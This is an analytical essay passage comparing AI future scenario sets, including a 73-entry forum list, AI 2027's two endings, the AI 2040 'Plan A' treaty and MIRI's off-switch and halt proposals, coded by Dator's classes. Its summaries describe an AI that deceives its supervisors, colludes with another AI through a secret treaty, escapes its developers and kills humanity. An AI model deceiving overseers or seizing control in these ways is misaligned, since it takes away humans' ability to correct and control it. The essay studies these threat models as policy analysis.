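Tegmark's Self-destruction outcome could happen slowly, since Conn mentions a climate crisis that leads to nuclear or biological disaster. But everyone dies in that outcome, and AI isn't the cause. Tegmark's list has no future in which fairly ordinary AI ruins society and leaves survivors.

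### What seventy-three futures add

*60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstorm on an internet forum partly inspired by Tegmark's outcomes, is a much longer list that has grown to 73 entries. The compiler sorted them by whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and by what happens to humanity.

| Group | Entries | Example | Most likely codes |
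| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI: people prevent it | 10 | A treaty caps computing power | Discipline or continued growth |
| No AGI: humans die out first | 3 | A meteor strikes | Collapse |
| No AGI: society takes another path | 4 | Humanity stops innovating and forgets the idea | Other, collapse or transformation |
| No AGI: other factors | 5 | AGI needs too much energy | Continued growth |
| AGI: humans die | 8 | Competing AIs use up the resources people need | Collapse |
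| AGI: life is somewhat normal | 23 | AGI develops over decades or centuries | Continued growth or transformation |
| AGI: humans are very different | 11 | People link their minds together | Transformation |
| AGI: the universe gets optimised | 9 | An AI spreads the values of 2027 everywhere | Transformation |

The list covers all four of Dator's classes. It includes the ordinary continuation that Tegmark left out, for example in an entry where AGI proves impossible and humanity keeps making progress in other fields. It also includes a stagnant society that produces few new ideas but lives on sustainably, which is close to the "flat" image Dator set aside.

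Much of the extra length comes from small variations. Two entries differ only in whether the AI that turns people into paperclips is conscious. Three describe a single decisive act that makes AGI impossible, and differ in whether humans, cyborgs or a narrow AI carry it out. Another two differ mainly in whether the American or the Chinese government ends up ruling the world.

Most entries are only a few sentences long, which also makes them hard to code. The treaty entry describes how governments limit computing power but not what people give up, so it could be coded as either continued growth or discipline. Adding a page about ordinary life under the treaty would improve coverage more than adding ten more ways to prevent AGI.

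The numbers are also weak evidence of what is likely. AGI appears in 51 of the 73 entries, but that reflects what the compiler and readers found interesting to imagine. The same caution applies to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a chart of 26 ways humans and AI might coexist. In most of them, people surrender control.

The list has 73 entries but no clear case of Kasirzadeh's slow collapse. The closest entry is a future in which competing AIs gradually leave too few resources for humans, but it requires AGI and ends in extinction. Another entry mentions economic collapse, but only as a distraction that keeps researchers from building AGI. The compiler's categories start from whether AGI exists, so contributors have little reason to consider a society that breaks down because of many weaker systems.

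## AI 2027 and scenarios of deliberate restraint

In most of the scenarios so far, restraint is a treaty that lets growth continue, a by-product of an arms race or, in Tegmark's list, a police state. A few writers have centred their stories on the attempt to slow AI down. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox, in their introduction to a later interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

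### One story with two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they had a version they found plausible. That version ended with the United States and China racing to build ever more powerful AI. They then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland, one of the five authors, explains in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vague story is more likely to come true, but he thinks a specific one is worth working through even if it is unlikely.

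The two versions are the same until autumn 2027. The leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, uses AI to automate AI research. Its newest system, Agent-4, speeds up that research 70-fold, but it also has goals of its own and lies to the people who supervise it. A committee has to decide whether to carry on.

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of people, and the successor wins the trust of politicians and generals. By 2029 most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AIs, and together they create a new AI. In mid-2030, that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans are in the way of its factories.

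In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a new series of models that reason in readable English. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, but it follows instructions. By 2029 robots are common and many people live on a basic income. Around 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings democracy to China, countries join a world government under American control, and people start to settle the solar system.

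The race ending counts as a collapse under the rule that any massacre is a collapse, whatever the killers build afterwards. But the classification depends heavily on the date at which the coder stops. A coder who stopped at the end of 2027, when the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier, would probably choose continued growth, while one who stopped at the end of 2029 would choose transformation. The slowdown ending is also a transformation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their chapter on 2029 "Transformation".

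### How much the slowdown slows

The slowdown lasts about three months. The first of the safer models speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, so OpenBrain still makes as much progress on algorithms in a month as it would in 20 months without AI. In January 2028 its second safer model is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, and from then on the company moves ahead again.

Very little of this restrains anyone except Agent-4. The US president shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies, but OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The United States and China don't agree to slow down. When OpenBrain's researchers ask for more time in April 2028, the company refuses because its Chinese rival is too close. The economy then grows at a "stratospheric" rate.

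The slowdown is therefore a short delay before transformation. Nobody limits growth, and the delay's purpose is to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. Humans can still overrule the machines at the end, but real control belongs to a committee that began with 10 to 20 executives and officials.

Both endings nevertheless include a moment when restraint seems possible. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want to negotiate. The president refuses because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss several options in December 2027, including a complete pause, and choose none. By March 2028 most of the American public wants AI to stop, yet every presidential candidate promises some mixture of safety and beating China. Either moment could have led to a third ending, in which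 the government followed majority opinion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response by a reader who admired the scenario but considered only the race ending realistic. The response describes the slowdown ending as containing "wildly optimistic miracles". One of these is probably that researchers solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended, in about three months. They have the help of very fast AI systems, but others at MIRI think the problem may take decades.

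Much of the disagreement among people who want to slow AI down comes from different estimates of how long alignment will take. Someone who expects it to take three months needs only one cautious company with a small lead. Someone who expects ten years needs a treaty, and someone who expects several decades needs institutions that can outlast many governments.

### A slowdown with triple-digit growth

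In July 2026, the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario for the ten-year case. It is subtitled "Plan A", and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog of Scott Alexander, explains how. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of Plan A, but gives only his own opinions in the post. The plan has roughly these steps:

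1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They track down existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The group estimates that they would find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing.
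4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together, at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment and other problems.
6. Around 2040, when they are confident that AI is safe, they give it control of things like nuclear weapons and allow it to become superintelligent.

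After the last step, humans still make everyday policy and can overrule the AIs on most questions, but not on the most dangerous ones. For example, an AI can refuse an order to launch a nuclear attack.

Plan A restrains AI for a decade, a real sacrifice, since both countries could have had superintelligence much sooner. The two countries also confine the AI-driven part of the economy to special zones that all parties monitor. The resulting growth is restrained compared with what was possible, but far faster than anything people have experienced. Rodriguez and Cox write that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A basic payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In the World Economic Forum's fastest scenario, by comparison, world growth is close to 10% a year.

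The best code is therefore discipline for the AI sector during the 2030s and transformation for society. Alexander would probably agree, since he calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and presents Plan A as a way to avoid that. Larsen, another of the authors, similarly wants to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. He told Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) that he wants AI development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

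Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms treaties tend to break down, and he notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms will eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary university hardware, where no inspector could find it. Delaying AI also prolongs the world's exposure to other risks that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Most of these arguments apply even more strongly to restraint meant to be permanent.

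### Tool AI and defensive technology

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, published two scenarios for 2035 called AI Pathways. It offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. It also worked with Metaculus to write forecasting questions about milestones in the scenarios.

In the Tool AI pathway, people build AI that is powerful but easy to control because it has limited "agency", meaning it does little on its own initiative. Supporters of the other pathway, d/acc (defensive or decentralised acceleration), want many different groups to speed up the development of technologies that protect people. In its notes for a podcast about the project, the Future of Life Institute associates Tool AI with human oversight and democratic control, and presents both pathways as alternatives to a race towards human-level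 AI.

Under Tool AI, people limit the kind of AI they build, but this need not slow the economy. Drug discovery and weather forecasting don't obviously require an AI that pursues its own goals. If these tools made people richer every year, the society would be an example of continued growth. It would be an example of discipline only if people gave up a lot of wealth to keep AI limited, for example by refusing to automate most office work after their competitors abroad had done so.

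The case for treating d/acc as discipline is weaker, since d/acc asks people to speed up some technologies. Critics also doubt that it would be enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

### The off switch and the halt

Barnett and Scher belong to MIRI's technical governance team, and they want much stronger restraint than anyone else in this section. They describe four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI:

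- In Light-Touch, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, as they did when the paper came out.
- In US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to dominate other countries.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects.
- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and eventually use them.

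The "off switch" is a collection of laws, institutions and technical tools. Countries could build it without deciding in advance to use it, and Barnett and Scher hope this will attract people who don't share their fear of extinction. It would also be useful against terrorists with dangerous AI, for example. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries might control it.

A halt would have up to three stages. If an emergency triggered it, such as an AI escaping from its developers, governments would first deal with that. They would then impose a pause lasting months or years. An American pause might be enough at this stage if the United States were far ahead, but otherwise China would have to join. The pause would give governments time to prepare a moratorium, which could last for decades, until researchers can justify believing that AI development is safe to resume.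 Barnett and Scher mention a single international project as one way to resume development, but largely defer the question.

Enforcement relies mainly on chips, as in Plan A. Training advanced AI takes many chips, which are hard to hide in large numbers and which few companies can make. Barnett and Scher warn that this approach may not keep working, because better algorithms need fewer chips and more countries could learn to make their own.

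Their four scenarios can also be checked for missing classes. Light-Touch is continued growth, US National Project is a transformation if it succeeds, and the halt is the best candidate for discipline. Threat of Sabotage slows AI, but each country would race ahead if its rivals let it, so society as a whole is best coded as continued growth. Collapse is missing, although Barnett and Scher consider a catastrophe the likely result of the present course. In their diagram of how the scenarios lead into one another, they assume that the world avoids a catastrophe at each step. That is reasonable in a research agenda about how to prevent one, but a ministry that used the four as a general scenario set would need to add a scenario in which the catastrophe happens.

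The table compares the different forms of restraint.

| Scenario | Who restrains whom | Means | How long | For what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | A committee restrains one company's AI | Shutting down Agent-4 and building models whose reasoning people can read | About three months | Control of AI, and victory over China |
| AI 2040, Plan A | The United States and China restrain each other and their companies | Licensed data centres and a shared ceiling on capability | About ten years | Safe superintelligence and shared wealth |
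| Tool AI | People restrain what they build | AI with limited agency | To 2035, when the scenario ends | Human oversight and democratic control |
| d/acc | Nobody in particular | Decentralised work on protective technology | To 2035, when the scenario ends | Safety without a central authority |
| Off Switch and Halt | A coalition of countries or another authority restrains everyone | Control of chips, inspections and a treaty | Years to decades | Human survival |

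### Pauses, halts and other priorities

For AI, it seems most useful to define restraint as a decision by people who could build or use more powerful AI not to do so. This definition excludes technical dead ends such as Slow Burn, but includes three situations with very different implications for society.

In a temporary pause, people stop until they have finished a particular task, and everyone expects to continue afterwards. The slowdown in *AI 2027* and the mid-2030s stop in Plan A are both pauses. An enforced halt, such as the moratorium that Barnett and Scher want, has no fixed end, and somebody checks that everyone obeys it. In a society with other priorities, people limit AI because they value something more than the growth it would bring. They might want children to learn from human teachers, or think that a person should be judged only by other people.

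These scenarios differ in what would happen if researchers proved that superintelligence is safe. A pause would end at once. A halt would probably end too, after some argument about the proof. A society that kept AI out of schools and courts for the sake of human relationships would have no reason to change its policy.

Discipline in Dator's sense means limiting growth for the sake of a higher aim. A pause doesn't qualify if growth continues or accelerates and society keeps its old aims, as happens in both scenarios by the AI Futures Project. A society with other priorities clearly qualifies if its limits substantially reduce growth, but a ban on AI judges in a booming economy would hardly be enough.

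An enforced halt is the difficult case to code. It could count as discipline, since survival is on Dator's list of aims and his definition doesn't require permanent limits. But a halt on the most advanced AI would leave companies free to use existing systems, so the economy could keep growing for years. The code then depends on how much growth people give up. If productivity growth comes to depend on AI, as the British officials expect, a halt lasting decades would be a large sacrifice, and a world that inspected data centres everywhere for that long would have reorganised itself considerably around survival. Discipline therefore seems the best code for a long moratorium, though continued growth is also plausible. Discipline would be the wrong code for the first few months, when little outside the AI industry has changed.

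None of the scenarios in the table clearly describes a society with other priorities. *AI 2027* comes closest, with one sentence about 2029 in which some people turn to religion or "hippie-style anti-consumerist ideas". They do so as individuals, while the robot economy keeps growing.

### Whether restraint is too implausible to include

Scenario writers could defend leaving out strict restraint by arguing that it won't happen. The most familiar reason is competition. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, as OpenBrain does, and a country that slows down alone may lose much more. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt in the United States alone wouldn't be stable in the long run because other countries would eventually catch up, and they admit that there currently isn't enough political will for a halt.

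The difficulty of verifying an agreement makes competition harder to overcome. In *AI 2027*, engineers on both sides think they can build the tools to enforce an agreement, but neither government trusts the tools to catch the other cheating. Plan A would leave about 66 known chips for every hidden one. That ratio would offer less protection under a complete halt, because the known chips would do no dangerous research while the hidden ones continued to do it. Plan A reduces this problem by letting the inspected projects keep advancing for most of the decade. A halt can't do that, so its inspectors would have to find more of the hidden chips or limit the spread of better algorithms.

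A critique of Plan A on the website Algorism calls it the best blueprint so far but argues that its weakest point is conduct rather than technology. Inspectors can count chips, but the agreement also depends on how people behave. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that Plan A leaves AI companies in private hands, although a government frightened enough to make a deal with China would probably take them over too.

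According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. This argues against the fear of superintelligence behind a pause or a halt, but it doesn't apply to people who want to limit AI because of its effects on work or education, since they may object to systems that already exist.

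These are good reasons to think a worldwide halt is unlikely, and even better reasons to think it might fail after a few years. They are weaker as reasons to leave it out, because the same scenario sets include many other unlikely events. *AI 2027* has two AIs design a joint successor to enforce a secret treaty. The Centre for Future Generations describes an AI civilisation that spreads to other stars. If a set can include these, its authors need to explain why a long treaty between two governments is too far-fetched.

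The AI Futures Project has also shown how much the judgement depends on what is assumed about American politics. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China wants a slowdown and the American government prefers to keep racing. For Plan A, the group instead assumed that the United States would make only good decisions while other countries behaved as they normally would, and the result was a ten-year agreement. The group concluded that China would plausibly agree, partly because China is behind and an enforced draw would suit it.

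American politics is too hard to predict to justify treating restraint as impossible. The reader who expected a government takeover pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol. The ban didn't work well, but a scenario writer in 1910 who left it out as unrealistic would have missed something important.

A group can also leave restraint out of its scenarios because of their purpose. *AI 2027* ends with a reminder that it is a forecast and not a recommendation, and the group kept its recommendations for a later project. The British officials similarly left out the policies they wanted to test. These omissions are therefore little evidence about what could happen.

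### An image that people already act on

Dator's classes come from images of the future that people act on, not from forecasts. By that standard, restraint belongs in a set of AI scenarios if enough people believe in it and act on that belief.

Some people are clearly working towards deliberate restraint. MIRI spent most of its first two decades on technical research and in 2023 began to shift towards policy and communication. Its governance team has listed about 400 research questions, many of them about how to stop AI development and check that it stays stopped. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A. Alexander writes that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology the plan requires. This technology could make an agreement easier to reach, so the scenario may slightly raise the chance of the restraint it describes.

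Plan A also treats restraint as a normal political position. In its version of the 2028 presidential election, the candidates consider five plans, which SmarterX, an industry blog, summarises:

- Plan A: a slowdown that the United States and China verify together
- Plan B: a coalition led by the United States against China
- Plan C: strong safety regulation, even if it uses up the American lead
- Plan D: a race to superintelligence with light rules
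- Plan S: a global moratorium that shuts everything down

These plans, all from one imaginary election, include several kinds of restraint. But no scenario in the British or World Economic Forum sets is built around restraint.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a small number of people who worry about extinction and read each other's work. It shows that the image exists and that people spend money and time on it, but not that governments are likely to adopt it. SmarterX reports that Roetzer, a commentator who finds much of the election scenario realistic, doubts that Plan A is viable. However, scenario writers included continued growth without first requiring proof that it was likely.

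A more serious weakness is that the most detailed scenarios of restraint come from people who want it. In an interview with Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo defends this method, which he calls "scenario scrutiny". He argues that writing out the full story is a hard test for a plan, because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody works through the steps. This is true of the technical steps, and the group deserves credit for giving critics so many details to attack. But the story still assumes that one of the two main countries never makes a bad decision, which brings it close to the "best case" that Dator forbids.

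A scenario set needs a version of restraint with drawbacks as well as benefits. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they list slower benefits from AI among its disadvantages and see a medium risk that it would lock the world into something harmful, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. A scenario set in 2045 could follow a patient whose disease a better AI might have cured, an inspector who can enter any data centre in the world, and a government that has started to use the inspection system against its opponents. It could also include people who are glad to have kept their jobs and would vote to keep the limits even if the danger had passed.
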